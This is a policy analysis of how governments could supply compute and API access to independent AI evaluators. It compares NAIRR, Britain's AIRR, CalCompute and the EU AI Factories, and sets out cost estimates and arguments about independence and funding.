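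On 1 September 2026, NSF announced an Operations Center to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will run a single website for applicants, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, and train users.

The centre's $35 million is a total, although some reports describe it as a yearly budget. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids, offered one award of up to $35 million for up to five years, and Bruch confirms that San Diego received $35 million over five years. That averages $7 million a year, little more than a tenth of what the task force wanted for the operating organisation.

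NSF's terms also bar the award from paying for research projects, the hardware researchers use, or competitions to choose and fund new resources. The new money therefore buys staff and software, and evaluators shouldn't expect more chips from it. NSF will review the centre after 24 months and could renew it for another five years.

NAIRR has not been established in law. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* describes it as becoming a permanent part of NSF's work, after a pilot that was due to expire in January 2026, but this makes it permanent only as an agency programme. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law, and MeriTalk reported in September that NAIRR still lacked permanent status. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to decide separately how much to spend.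 Government Executive also reports that NSF began terminating large numbers of research grants in April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes. An evaluator planning several years of work on NAIRR therefore has some reason to worry about a change of priorities.

### Who supplies the computing

Companies supply much of what NAIRR provides. During the pilot, UIDP, a group that connects universities and companies, put NSF's investment at $30 million and industry's in-kind contributions at $80 million a year. The table shows the contributions that matter most to evaluators. Most of the commitments date from the start of the pilot, so some recipients will already have used part of them.

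| Supplier | Commitment to the pilot | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded computing centres | Time on AI chips | Run open-weight models and study their internals |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts | Query OpenAI's closed models |
| Anthropic | API access for 10 researchers working on climate change | Nothing, unless the project concerns climate |
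| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure cloud credits | Rent chips, or query OpenAI's models through Azure |
| Nvidia | $30 million, including $24 million of cloud computing | Run open-weight models, when the service is available |
| Voltage Park | 1 million GPU-hours | Run open-weight models |

OpenAI's contribution is the only one in the table with evaluations listed as a purpose. The million dollars would pay for 100 of the $10,000 evaluations in the earlier example, or for fewer than three exercises the size of ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra. The same money also has to cover research on safety and on AI's effects on society.

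Donated resources can disappear at short notice. By January 2026, the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were "on pause", according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a guide for applicants (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were still on the list of suppliers.

The federally funded machines are more dependable. Dahan and colleagues list five systems with a total of 1,360 Nvidia H100 or closely related Grace Hopper chips. The largest, Vista in Texas, has 608. There are also several hundred older A100 chips, which can run smaller models. NSF allocates some of these machines through ACCESS as well as NAIRR, and ACCESS is open to researchers who have no NSF grant.

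### How a project gets time

Applicants can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time. They have to explain the project's purpose, show that their team is ready, and calculate how much they need in GPU-hours, tokens, credits or dollars. At least two reviewers assess each proposal in a roughly monthly cycle. A committee then matches the successful projects to resources, and may change the amount or offer a different machine. Applicants hear back within three months. Successful applicants get access one to three weeks later and have 12 months to use the award.

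NAIRR has no standard award size. Dahan and colleagues give teachers a sample calculation in which a course of 150 students needs 3,000 GPU-hours for final projects. Companies sometimes offer far more through the Deep Partnerships track, in which they work closely with researchers. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* advertised up to $3.5 million in Azure credits from Microsoft for large scientific problems. Close collaboration helps someone designing a drug, but an evaluator testing Microsoft's own products would need more distance from the company.

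Applicants can get a small allocation more quickly through a start-up award, which lasts up to three months and covers one resource. The application is an online form with an optional one-page document. NAIRR makes these awards within two weeks, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). This speed suits an evaluator who wants to see whether a new open-weight model is worth a full study, since a standard award could easily arrive after the developer has released another model.

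Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists nonprofits among the US-based institutions eligible to apply, along with universities, public agencies, and startups and small businesses that have federal grants. An American nonprofit such as METR or Transluce therefore qualifies, though individual suppliers may set narrower rules. Everyone on the project must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, but they need to be citizens only to use a few of the machines.

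Some other conditions fit evaluation badly. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to apply only when they can start using the resources immediately, so an evaluator can't keep an award in reserve for the next important model release. Recipients must also make their research products openly available. If those products include a test's questions, releasing them would spoil the test for later models. NSF could solve this by letting evaluators publish their results and methods but keep some questions private.

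The matching process creates a more serious problem for anyone who tests closed models. The committee includes representatives of every organisation that supplies resources. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can have their proposals hidden from the other suppliers, but those who ask for a company's credits can't. OpenAI could therefore learn from a NAIRR proposal who plans to test its models and how, just as it can from an application to its own credit scheme. Reviewers pick the successful projects before the committee meets, which limits a company's influence over the selection. NSF could limit that influence further by telling companies only how many credits to supply.

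### How many projects test AI models

NSF's totals don't show how many of the 800 or so research projects that NAIRR has supported are evaluations of AI models. Based on descriptions of individual awards, at least two clearly are.

Mark Crovella, a computer scientist at Boston University, received an award to audit language models for "socially undesirable behavior" with his colleague Evimaria Terzi. The Brink's *Is AI Biased against Some Groups and Spreading Misinformation and Extreme Views?* presents the project as a way to find out whether AI is trustworthy and safe. Outside evaluators do this kind of work, and a public supercomputer is well suited to it if the models are open-weight.

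The other is Vivek Srikumar's project at the University of Utah, which tests the accuracy, robustness and bias of compressed language models. Compression reduces the memory a model needs, for example by storing each of its numbers less precisely. The project matters to other evaluators because a group with only a few chips may have to test a compressed copy, and if compression changes how the model behaves, the results may not apply to the original.

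Other awards are harder to classify. According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), the first 35 projects included research on the safety and security of language models, which could mean building safer models as well as testing existing ones. A project at NYU Tandon aims to make vision-language models follow safety rules more reliably. Its main purpose is to change models, so it probably shouldn't count as evaluation.

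Large company-backed awards seem to go to projects other than AI evaluation. Microsoft Research's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025) describes finalists for its biggest Azure awards who are working on problems such as cement, carbon capture, Alzheimer's disease and chip design. The closest to an evaluation is a project on Alzheimer's that will turn its own AI tools into an open benchmark.

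NAIRR's priorities have also shifted somewhat. Its first call for proposals prioritized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" over other subjects, according to an NSF bulletin. By January 2026, the leading research priority combined scientific discovery with "AI interpretability, security and trust". Dahan and colleagues still list benchmarking models for capabilities, security and trust among suitable projects, so evaluators remain eligible. But they now compete with many more scientists who only want to use AI.

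### Britain, California and the European Union

Britain has a much closer link between public computing and evaluation because its main evaluator is part of the government. The country's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol (5,448 Grace Hopper chips) and Dawn in Cambridge (1,024 Intel chips). Isambard-AI has about four times as many chips as the five newest American systems combined. In 2025, the government said it would expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030.

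The AI Security Institute has advertised priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing through AIRR and a national supercomputer programme. That helps with open-weight models and with research on how models work. The Institute still needs companies' cooperation to test closed models, as shown by its difficulty in checking OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5.

Evaluators outside the institute have to apply for AIRR time through ordinary research calls, which are open to researchers based in Britain and sometimes to small companies. One route has offered up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access programmes, also lists a cloud pilot at Britain's Hartree Centre, but the pilot's deadline had already passed.

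The AI Security Institute's own grants are more generous to outsiders because they can include money for staff. Its Alignment Project has offered grants of up to £1 million, plus Amazon cloud credits for those who need them. In the first round, the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. The project funds alignment research, so it would probably reject a proposal only to benchmark a new model. But the combination of cash and computing suits small evaluators much better than machine time alone.

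California is planning a public cloud called CalCompute but has not built it. A law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 created a group of experts and officials to design it, if possible within the University of California. Their report is due by 1 January 2027. The state has not decided how large CalCompute will be or who can use it, so evaluators still have a chance to influence the rules. If the state adopts its expert panel's idea of a surcharge on auditors' fees, it would be reasonable to reserve some of the computing for evaluators.

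The European Union has chosen 19 sites for "AI Factories", which combine public supercomputers with training and technical help. Some already have powerful machines, while others are still installing them. The scheme favours startups and small companies, which can apply for free computing time. Awards for companies have included a small "playground" award of 5,000 GPU-hours and a faster one of up to 50,000. A commercial evaluator may therefore get public computing time more easily in Europe than in the United States, where a startup generally needs a federal grant to qualify. Universities have separate routes.

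| Scheme | Size | Who can apply | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | 1,360 newer Nvidia chips on federally funded machines, shared with other users, plus donations | US universities, nonprofits and agencies; some small companies | Running, but not established in law |
| AIRR (Britain) | Began with about 6,500 chips on two machines | Researchers in Britain; small companies under some calls | Running and expanding |
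| CalCompute (California) | Not decided | Not decided | Design due by 1 January 2027 |
| AI Factories (EU) | 19 sites | Startups, small companies, universities and public bodies | Partly running |

None of the schemes in the table reserves a share of its compute for outside evaluators. A government could do so with a small fraction of its chips. One per cent of the 1,360 newer American chips, running all year, would supply about 119,000 GPU-hours.

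### Running an open-weight model on a public cluster

A larger model would use up 119,000 GPU-hours faster because it needs more chips. The weights of an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 chips. The model also needs memory for the transcripts it is processing, and clusters often group chips in eights, so an evaluator would request 16.

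In the earlier example, 500 runs produced 100,000 output tokens each, or 50 million in total. If the 16 chips handle many runs at once and together produce 1,000 output tokens a second, including the time spent reading input, the evaluation takes about 14 hours:

50,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 50,000 seconds ≈ 14 hours

14 hours × 16 chips ≈ 220 GPU-hours

Renting the chips would cost about $670 at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour. The same evaluation on GPT-6 Astra would cost $4,600 to $12,000 at list prices, depending on caching. The actual speed could be much higher or lower than assumed, because it depends heavily on how well the evaluator sets up the software. Even at a fifth of the assumed speed, the reserved share of 119,000 GPU-hours would be enough for more than 100 such evaluations a year.

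The evaluator also gets white-box access without asking anyone. Reading a model's internals takes little extra computing, as the access experiment described earlier found, but storing them can take a lot of space. If one layer produces 8,000 numbers for each token, at two bytes each, saving that layer's output for a billion tokens would fill 16 terabytes. An evaluator would normally save only a sample.

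Retraining needs much more memory. A common method of training every parameter uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to store information about how each one is changing. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. This is about a third of Vista, and few applicants could expect that much of a shared machine. A model with 70 billion parameters would need only 14 chips. Evaluators can also freeze the original model and train a small addition to it, which needs far less memory and is often enough to test whether somebody could remove the safeguards.

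Public clusters are less convenient for agents than for ordinary calculations. Many end each job after a day or two, but one of Epoch AI's MirrorCode runs took 19 days. For a run that long, the evaluator would need software that saves the agent's progress and resumes it in the next job. A hacking exercise also needs separate target machines, on which the agent can install programs and break things. Some NAIRR resources, such as the Jetstream2 cloud with its 360 A100 chips, are better suited to this because users can create their own virtual machines.

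Cluster administrators may still refuse to host hacking tests, since few universities would want to be the source of another incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. To support these tests, a public scheme would need an isolated part of the cluster and staff who understood the risks. That setup would cost more than ordinary machine time, but evaluators could share it.

### Three ways to reach a closed model

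Evaluators can use a closed model through a national research cloud only if the developer sells or donates access, or agrees to put the model on a government-controlled machine.

Donated access, such as OpenAI's credits for NAIRR, is the simplest kind. Universities can also pass on credits, and *After the Award* includes a University of Toronto scheme that awards credits for Claude. These credits have the same limits as the ones companies give evaluators directly.

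Microsoft Research says that NAIRR researchers with Azure credits can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's own service, along with many others in its catalogue, except those that must be bought through Azure's marketplace. For an evaluator, these credits are more flexible than credits from a single developer, because the same award can pay for chips to run an open-weight model and for queries to some closed ones. But Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so the evaluator would be relying on a donor with a large stake in the result.

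A government could pay for API access itself instead of relying on donated credits. NAIRR would need a new budget for this, because it mostly distributes machine time and donated services. With $1 million a year, it could spend as much each year as OpenAI committed in credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts over the whole pilot, and it could let evaluators choose which company's models to test.

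The remaining option is a secure public facility, which would give evaluators access that credits can't buy. The developer would install its model on an isolated government machine, where evaluators would run their tests. They could take away approved results but could not copy the weights. If the facility's staff kept the logs, the developer wouldn't see the test questions. Depending on the agreement, evaluators might get white-box access or a version of the model without safety training.

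Companies have already put closed models on government machines for other reasons. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories. The agreement shows that OpenAI will let its weights leave its own data centres if it trusts the host. OpenAI might still refuse outside evaluators, since the agreement was for scientific research by government employees and contractors with strict security rules.

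NAIRR already includes some of the technology for hosting sensitive material. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead NAIRR Secure, which explores protected computing for confidential data such as medical records. Developers of closed models, like hospitals with patient records, want outsiders to learn something from material they must not take away. OpenMined, a nonprofit that contributes to NAIRR, has also worked with Anthropic and the British institute on a "secure enclave", a protected area of a chip that keeps the model secret from the evaluator and the test secret from the developer. Their pilot used GPT-2, an old open-weight model, as a stand-in. Today's models are much larger, and white-box tests would be harder to allow because a model's internals can reveal how its developer built it.

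The chips for such a facility would be affordable. If a closed model also needed 16 chips, keeping it available all year would take about 140,000 GPU-hours, or $420,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Security staff, inspections and specialist engineers would probably cost more. The hardest part would be getting the model, since a company could refuse, send an older version or take months to install a new one. A legislature could require companies to deposit their models, but it would have to convince them, or a court, that the facility was at least as secure as their own. The EU's Code of Practice is more modest, because signatories can keep their models on their own premises.

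### What evaluators miss without closed models

An evaluator with only a public cluster can test very capable open-weight models, but not the best models, which are closed. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale in early December. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind, so a public cluster that barred Chinese models would double the delay. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber security, one of the fields where evaluators most want early warning.

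Suppose a closed model released in January can break into a type of server that earlier models couldn't. An evaluator limited to open-weight models would first see this ability in April by the general estimate, or in July or August by the estimate for cyber security. If the developer releases a new model every two months, it would have released three more by August. The true delay is longer, because companies finish and use their models before selling them.

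The delay matters less for some purposes. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so evaluators have good reason to study what it can do and how easily people can remove its safeguards. They can start on the day of release if they already have computing time. Otherwise, they would wait about two weeks for a NAIRR start-up award or up to about four months for a standard award, which could be longer than the gap between open and closed models. A standing allocation for a few evaluators, renewed each year, would remove that wait.

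Public clusters can also reduce the API credits an evaluation needs. An evaluator could write tasks, fix its scaffold and do practice runs on an open-weight model, then pay only for the scored run on a closed model. If the scored run cost $10,000 and practice used as many tokens, this would cut the API bill from $20,000 to $10,000. The evaluator would still need some practice runs on the closed model, because a scaffold that brings out one model's best performance may limit another's.

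## The case for public funding and the objections to it

The argument that governments should pay for evaluators' compute or API credits has five premises:

1. Independent evaluation benefits many people who don't pay for it, so markets supply too little.
2. A lack of compute or credits prevents valuable evaluations.
3. Evaluators lose some independence when the companies they test supply these resources.
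4. Governments can supply them without creating a worse threat to independence.
5. Public supply works better than the alternatives.

Different authors defend different parts of this argument. Some who distrust company support still want companies, not taxpayers, to pay.

### Why markets supply too little evaluation

Suppose a test of a new model costs $15,000, and each of 100 hospitals would gain $500 from knowing the result. Together they would gain $50,000, but no hospital will pay $15,000 for a $500 benefit, and each can read the result for free if someone else pays. Published evaluation results fit economists' definition of a public good well, because one person's use leaves no less for others and the publisher can't easily exclude anyone.

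Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use a formal model to argue that private producers spend too little on benchmarks. In their model, society should spend on a benchmark until one more dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. A private producer stops earlier because it captures only part of that benefit. For example, if spending I million dollars produces benefits worth 2√I million, the best amount for society is $1 million, but a producer that captures a quarter of the benefits does best by spending $62,500, a sixteenth as much. The model assumes that producers capture only part of the benefit and doesn't estimate how much, so it explains why a shortfall would occur but not how large it is.

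Markets also work badly for evaluation because buyers can't easily check its quality. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes benchmark scores as a "credence good", because buyers use them to judge abilities they can't assess themselves. A hospital, for example, can't easily tell an accurate safety score from a flattering one, so it may not reward the better evaluator. More money wouldn't fix this unless someone also checked the evaluators' work.

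The obvious objection to the public-goods argument is that some people already pay for evaluation. Developers pay to reassure customers, and Illinois will soon require large developers to buy audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers would make good customers because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer has reason to keep its results from rivals, and an Illinois auditor only has to check whether the developer complied with the law. Neither has much reason to publish findings on questions the developer would rather avoid. Donors do pay for such work, as METR's recent $71 million in commitments shows. The public-goods argument therefore supports subsidising evaluation, but it doesn't show that a government should provide the subsidy or that the subsidy should be compute.

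A public funder would also have to accept some secrecy, because taxpayers would be paying for test questions they couldn't see. Esposito and Zhang point out that publishing a benchmark's procedures makes it more valid, but publishing its questions makes it less valid. They recommend protected pools of live questions under independent governance, with "public or quasi-public investment".

### Whether compute is what evaluators lack

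Hugging Face argues that many evaluators are now limited more by money for compute than by technical ability. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* supports this with the example of Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which has a permanent evaluation team and a multiyear mandate but no dedicated compute on the public record. The paper also recommends that international bodies give African institutions dedicated compute, multiyear funding, and authority over what to evaluate.

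However, compute was not the problem in one of the study's cases. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a fetal ultrasound project that was led from Barcelona and ran on a single consumer-grade chip. African institutions did not design the evaluation or do the analysis. They lacked the expertise, institutional capacity and authority, which free machine time would not have provided.

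Staff are probably the tighter limit for the field as a whole. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of the most advanced AI. If 300 people each completed six $10,000 evaluations a year, they would use $18 million in tokens. There would be too few people to use a much larger public stock of credits, unless the tests became far more expensive. Esposito and Zhang expect the shortage of experts to get worse, because telling better models apart requires harder questions, which few people can write.

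Some evaluations need information that evaluators can't get by querying a model, however much compute they have. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) finds that outside evaluators fill gaps in companies' reports but are limited when developers disclose little. For example, a model's environmental impact depends partly on where its data centres are, and one interviewee said that some compute providers won't reveal even the zip code.

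Supporters of public credits can reply that staff take years to train, while a group that already has staff and tasks can use credits immediately. Many university groups that test released models are in this position, but the argument does not hold for evaluators in general.

### Whether company support is worth replacing

Koivula and Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press, argue that financial dependence threatens independence. They give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud. They also cite research showing that such incentives bias financial audits in favour of management.

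The comparison with Enron exaggerates the danger of API credits. Arthur Andersen could spend its fees on anything, while an evaluator can spend credits only on one company's models. No study has shown that credits change evaluators' findings. The pressure that Brundage and colleagues describe comes mainly from an evaluator's need for the developer's cooperation to test future models, and public credits would not remove that need.

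There is better evidence that companies influence which studies researchers do. They can do this without interfering with the results, by choosing which topics to support. In Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says that companies offering free access through the NAIRR pilot often specified which researchers or topics they would support. Anthropic's offer, for instance, was for climate change research.

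The premise applies most to evaluators that couldn't replace a company's credits, such as many university groups. Public credits would help these evaluators more than they would help METR.

### Whether a government would be a safer supplier

The NAIRR Task Force (2023) wanted civil rights and privacy groups to be able to use the National AI Research Resource for "research and evaluation". To limit any one agency's control, it proposed that a non-government organisation run the service, several agencies pay for the machines, and an outside evaluator review performance.

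But the design gave political appointees considerable power. Deputy and assistant secretaries from the participating agencies would sit on a steering committee, chaired by the head of the White House's AI office. The committee would choose the suppliers and decide how to allocate resources. This would stop a single agency from shutting out evaluators, but it would not stop a president who wanted all the agencies to do so. Congress would also have to keep funding the program.

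Governments also want their AI industries to succeed. In its call for bids, NSF said the NAIRR partnership was meant to "accelerate AI innovation and national competitiveness". According to Bruch, the new Operations Center is aligned with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute with West, goes further in the institute's *Did Sam Altman Accidentally Admit That the AI Bubble Is Here?*, describing the American government as almost committed to underwriting the AI market. Kak is a long-standing critic of the industry, but an official who has promised AI leadership would still have reason to dislike a report that the country's best model was dangerous.

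Governments and companies threaten evaluators' independence in different ways. A company cares about every report on its own models and can respond to each one. Few politicians would notice a $15,000 test, but they might cut off a whole subject they dislike, as NSF did when it ended some grants on detecting deepfakes. Government support would therefore make most individual reports safer, but losing it could affect many evaluators at once. Which threat is worse depends on the subject. A change of government poses little risk to someone testing whether models write reliable software, but a considerable risk to someone testing them for political or racial bias.

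Some critics doubt that governments have the necessary expertise. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that regulators can require evaluations but rarely know enough to design the criteria. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, ridicules the idea that governments can hire affordable AI experts out of a sense of mission. These are strong objections to a government building its own AI or running all the tests. They matter less if it only funds evaluators, because it can ask outside experts to review applications, as NAIRR does.

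Political dependence is easier to reduce than to remove. A government could provide three years of funding upfront and let an independent body decide who receives it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body that oversees evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. Evaluators could also limit how much of their income comes from any one government. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, thinks the American government is using its power over AI for harmful ends, but argues for redirecting that power instead of retreating from it. That is a reasonable long-term position, but evaluators who need money next year have to deal with the current government.

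### AI Now's criticism of a rented public cloud

The best-known criticism of public compute for AI predates most of the current debate about evaluators. In July 2021, the government asked for advice on a plan for NAIRR. AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) replied in October that the government should not build shared computing infrastructure at all.

Their main argument was that the government could not realistically avoid large technology companies in the short or medium term, because only those companies had enough machines and NAIRR would have to rent from them. The companies also supplied researchers' software, which influences what researchers study and how. A programme meant to "democratize" AI would therefore give more money to the companies that dominate it and make public research more dependent on them, which would make them harder to regulate. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded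 AI Now, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*.

They also thought the plan defined AI research too narrowly. Lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups had found many of the harms AI causes, and most of them didn't need a supercomputer to do so. The two organisations wanted NSF to spend the money on scholarships, neglected disciplines, placing social researchers in federal agencies, and forums where affected communities could influence decisions about AI. They also wanted NSF to stop letting companies co-fund its AI institutes.

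Kak and West (2024), in *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?*, applied the criticism to the Task Force's final plan. The plan set aside $2.25 billion for resource providers, with six-year contracts and a limit of $200 million per provider. Kak and West described this as a licensing scheme for commercial cloud companies. They saw CloudBank, an NSF service that offered researchers a choice of Amazon, Google, Microsoft or IBM, as the template. They also doubted that $2.6 billion could challenge an industry in which Amazon alone had pledged $35 billion for data centres in Virginia.

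Daniel Ho and three co-authors had answered the original criticism in The Hill's *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*. They argued that a few companies already dominated AI research, and that refusing to build a research cloud would make this worse. New PhDs in AI had once been equally likely to join a university or a company, but were now twice as likely to join a company. They wanted the government to buy commercial cloud credits at first and build its own machines for the long term. They argued that owning the machines would save money, because many universities had found commercial clouds three to eight times as expensive as their own systems. They also said the research cloud would let more people "develop, interrogate, or audit" AI. Three of the four worked at the Stanford institute that had first proposed the cloud.

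The institute's co-director, John Etchemendy, seems to have disagreed with them about public machines. Kak and West quote him saying in 2021 that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would soon be obsolete. If the government had followed his advice, there would have been no long-term alternative to renting, and AI Now's prediction would have been right.

Kak and West were wrong to treat the final plan as purely a licensing scheme. Besides commercial clouds, the Task Force listed university and federal computing centres and new machines dedicated to AI as possible providers. Under the spending limit, CloudBank's four companies could have received at most $800 million between them, a little over a third of the total. But West points out that Nvidia makes most of the relevant chips and would probably profit whoever owned the machines.

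Congress never provided the $2.25 billion, so the large subsidy didn't happen. Instead, NAIRR came to rely on private partners, more than 25 according to NSF, and many of them donate services and can attach conditions. The worry about subsidies has therefore been less important so far than the worry about company influence.

This criticism applies only partly to evaluators. Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, so a modest publicly owned cluster can support many tests of open-weight models without renting anything from Amazon or Google. Kak and West describe New York's Empire AI, a public alternative that combined $275 million from the state with $125 million from private donors to build a university-run computing centre. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) covers nine governments' efforts to develop public AI. But none of these projects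 can provide a closed model unless its developer agrees.

AI Now's Whittaker told FedScoop that "we should be auditing" corporate AI systems, but that this was only a minimum. More fundamentally, she questioned whether a handful of companies should have so much power at all. Finding that a model meets its safety standard doesn't answer that question, and public funding for evaluators is not a substitute for competition law. Still, AI Now's preference for funding people over machines fits the evidence that many evaluators are short of staff.

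### Paying the companies under test

Public API credits are more vulnerable to this criticism than public machines because the money goes straight to the developer. If a government buys $10 million in credits and the tokens cost the developer 40 cents per dollar of list price, the developer keeps $6 million. Public concern about the dangers of a company's product would lead taxpayers to increase that company's profits.

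The $10 million is too little to strengthen a leading developer much. Even if the smallest company covered by the Illinois audit law received all of it, its revenue would rise by only about 2 per cent. Paying developers for access may also make evaluations more credible, just as most readers would trust a restaurant critic who paid for dinner more than one who ate for free.

The developer's control over prices is a bigger problem. If the government promises to pay for every approved evaluation, the developer can raise its prices without losing that business. A large public buyer could negotiate a discount, but if the developer can cancel it, the developer keeps some of the leverage that public credits are supposed to remove. A fixed three-year price would protect evaluators better. Governments could also recover the cost through a levy on developers or require them to give evaluators free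 tokens.

### Whether those who create the risk should pay

Kalkar and colleagues argue that AI companies should pay for evaluation because they create the risks and profit from the products. They draw on an economic analysis of safety regulation, which holds that people doing something risky know more about the danger than others do but may spend too little on understanding or reducing it. Making companies pay for independent checks would use their money to correct this underspending. Koivula and Tlaie also want companies to pay, through a common fund.

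The strongest objection to using general taxes is that developers should pay instead, but this is compatible with public control. A legislature can collect a compulsory fee from developers and have an independent administrator spend it. The companies would have no more say over the evaluators than if taxpayers paid, so the disagreement is mainly about fairness and speed.

Companies might also pass the cost on to their customers. That may be fair, since customers benefit from the product, but it means a levy doesn't necessarily come out of developers' profits. The principle also applies less clearly to tests that have little to do with danger. A university that measures how well models translate Kiswahili is mostly producing useful knowledge rather than checking for a hazard, so the case for using taxes is stronger.

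Nobody has good evidence on which way of funding AI audits works best. Brundage and colleagues list payment by insurers, regulators, customers and industry-wide levies as alternatives to letting companies pay their own auditors. They think even a small levy could greatly expand auditing, but they don't recommend a model because so few studies have tested them. The Gujarat trial supports central payment combined with random assignment and checks, but the money could come from either taxes or a levy. The claim that public funding beats the alternatives is therefore the weakest part of the argument.

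### Five policies compared

The table compares five ways to support evaluators. "Speed" means how soon an evaluator could start using the support if a government acted now.

| Policy | Independence | Capacity | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted grants | High from developers; depends on the funder | Staff, tokens and machines | Taxpayers or donors pay everything | Months |
| Public credits | Developer doesn't choose recipients but controls the model | Tokens only | Taxpayers pay developers | Months, once there is a budget |
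| Reserved share of a public cluster | High for open-weight models | Machine time; no closed models | Low, if the machines exist | Weeks to months |
| Industry levy | High if an independent administrator makes awards | Staff, tokens and machines; potentially the most money | Developers pay, and perhaps their customers | Probably years |
| Legal duty to give free access | Developer can't lawfully withdraw access but may know who is testing | Tokens, and perhaps deeper access; no staff | Developers pay | Partly in place in the EU; probably years elsewhere |

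Grants are the most flexible option, but their renewal depends entirely on the funder's goodwill. Only a legal duty could give evaluators access to model versions that companies don't sell, so the EU's Code of Practice matters more than its voluntary status suggests. Reserving a share of public machine time for evaluators is the easiest policy to start. For example, NSF has announced a $100 million programme for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, and it could require each hub to reserve a share.

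### One university team for three years

A small American university team that wanted to test a new closed model every quarter for three years would test 12 models. If each model required $10,000 in tokens for the scored run and another $5,000 for practice runs, the team would need $180,000 in tokens. It would also employ a researcher half-time, at $50,000 a year, to write new tasks, adjust the scaffold and read transcripts, bringing the total cost to $330,000.

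Existing company schemes would hardly help. A yearly $1,000 grant from OpenAI would cover less than 2 per cent of the tokens, and only for OpenAI's models.

The next table shows how much of the $330,000 each policy would cover over the three years. It assumes that the grant, credits and cluster time are available from the start, but that any new American law takes 18 months to come into effect, about the time between the signing of the Illinois audit law and its first audits.

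| Policy | Amount covered | What the team still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted grant | $330,000 | Nothing, unless prices rise |
| Public credits | $180,000 | The researcher's salary |
| Reserved share of a public cluster | $36,000 | Most of the tokens, and the salary |
| Industry levy | $165,000 | Everything for the first six models |
| Legal duty to give free access | $90,000 | Tokens for the first six models, and the salary |

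An unrestricted grant works best, provided the funder commits all the money at the start. The team can test each model on the day it comes out and choose which company to test next. If a test costs more than expected, the team can run fewer tasks that quarter or spend less on something else. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, cost about 2.3 times as much per task as GPT-6 Astra, so a test budgeted at $15,000 for one model could cost $35,000 for another. The main risk is a delay before the project starts, since the AI Safety Fund took about ten months to make some of its awards.

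**Public credits** would pay for every test but not for staff to run them. If the university can't find $150,000 for the researcher, the credits may go unused. The team would also need one award for all three years. If it applied separately each quarter to a programme as slow as NAIRR's standard route, its credits for testing one model would often arrive after the next model had come out. At the margin assumed earlier, developers would keep $108,000 of the $180,000.

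**A reserved share of a public cluster** can't run the closed models, but the team could use it to practice on open-weight models. That might replace $3,000 of the $5,000 spent on practice tokens each quarter, saving $36,000 in total. By the earlier estimate of 220 GPU-hours for 500 runs, this would take about 800 GPU-hours, worth roughly $2,400 at $3 per GPU-hour. That is a very good return for the public, but the team would still have to find $294,000.

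An industry levy could eventually pay for the whole project, which would use about 0.1 per cent of a levy that raised $100 million a year. But the law would take effect too late for half of the tests, and the team might then struggle to get an award. It wants to choose its own models and questions, so it would probably have to compete for money from the account that Kalkar and colleagues set aside for shared methods and newcomers.

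**A legal duty to give free access** would save the team $90,000 once it took effect and cost developers about $36,000. The law would have to specify how much access is enough, because a developer could otherwise offer each team $1,000 in credits and claim to have complied. It would also have to define who counts as an evaluator, or anyone who wanted free tokens could apply. Strict criteria might exclude a small team with no security staff, so the requirements should be looser for people who only want to query released models than for those who want versions without safeguards.

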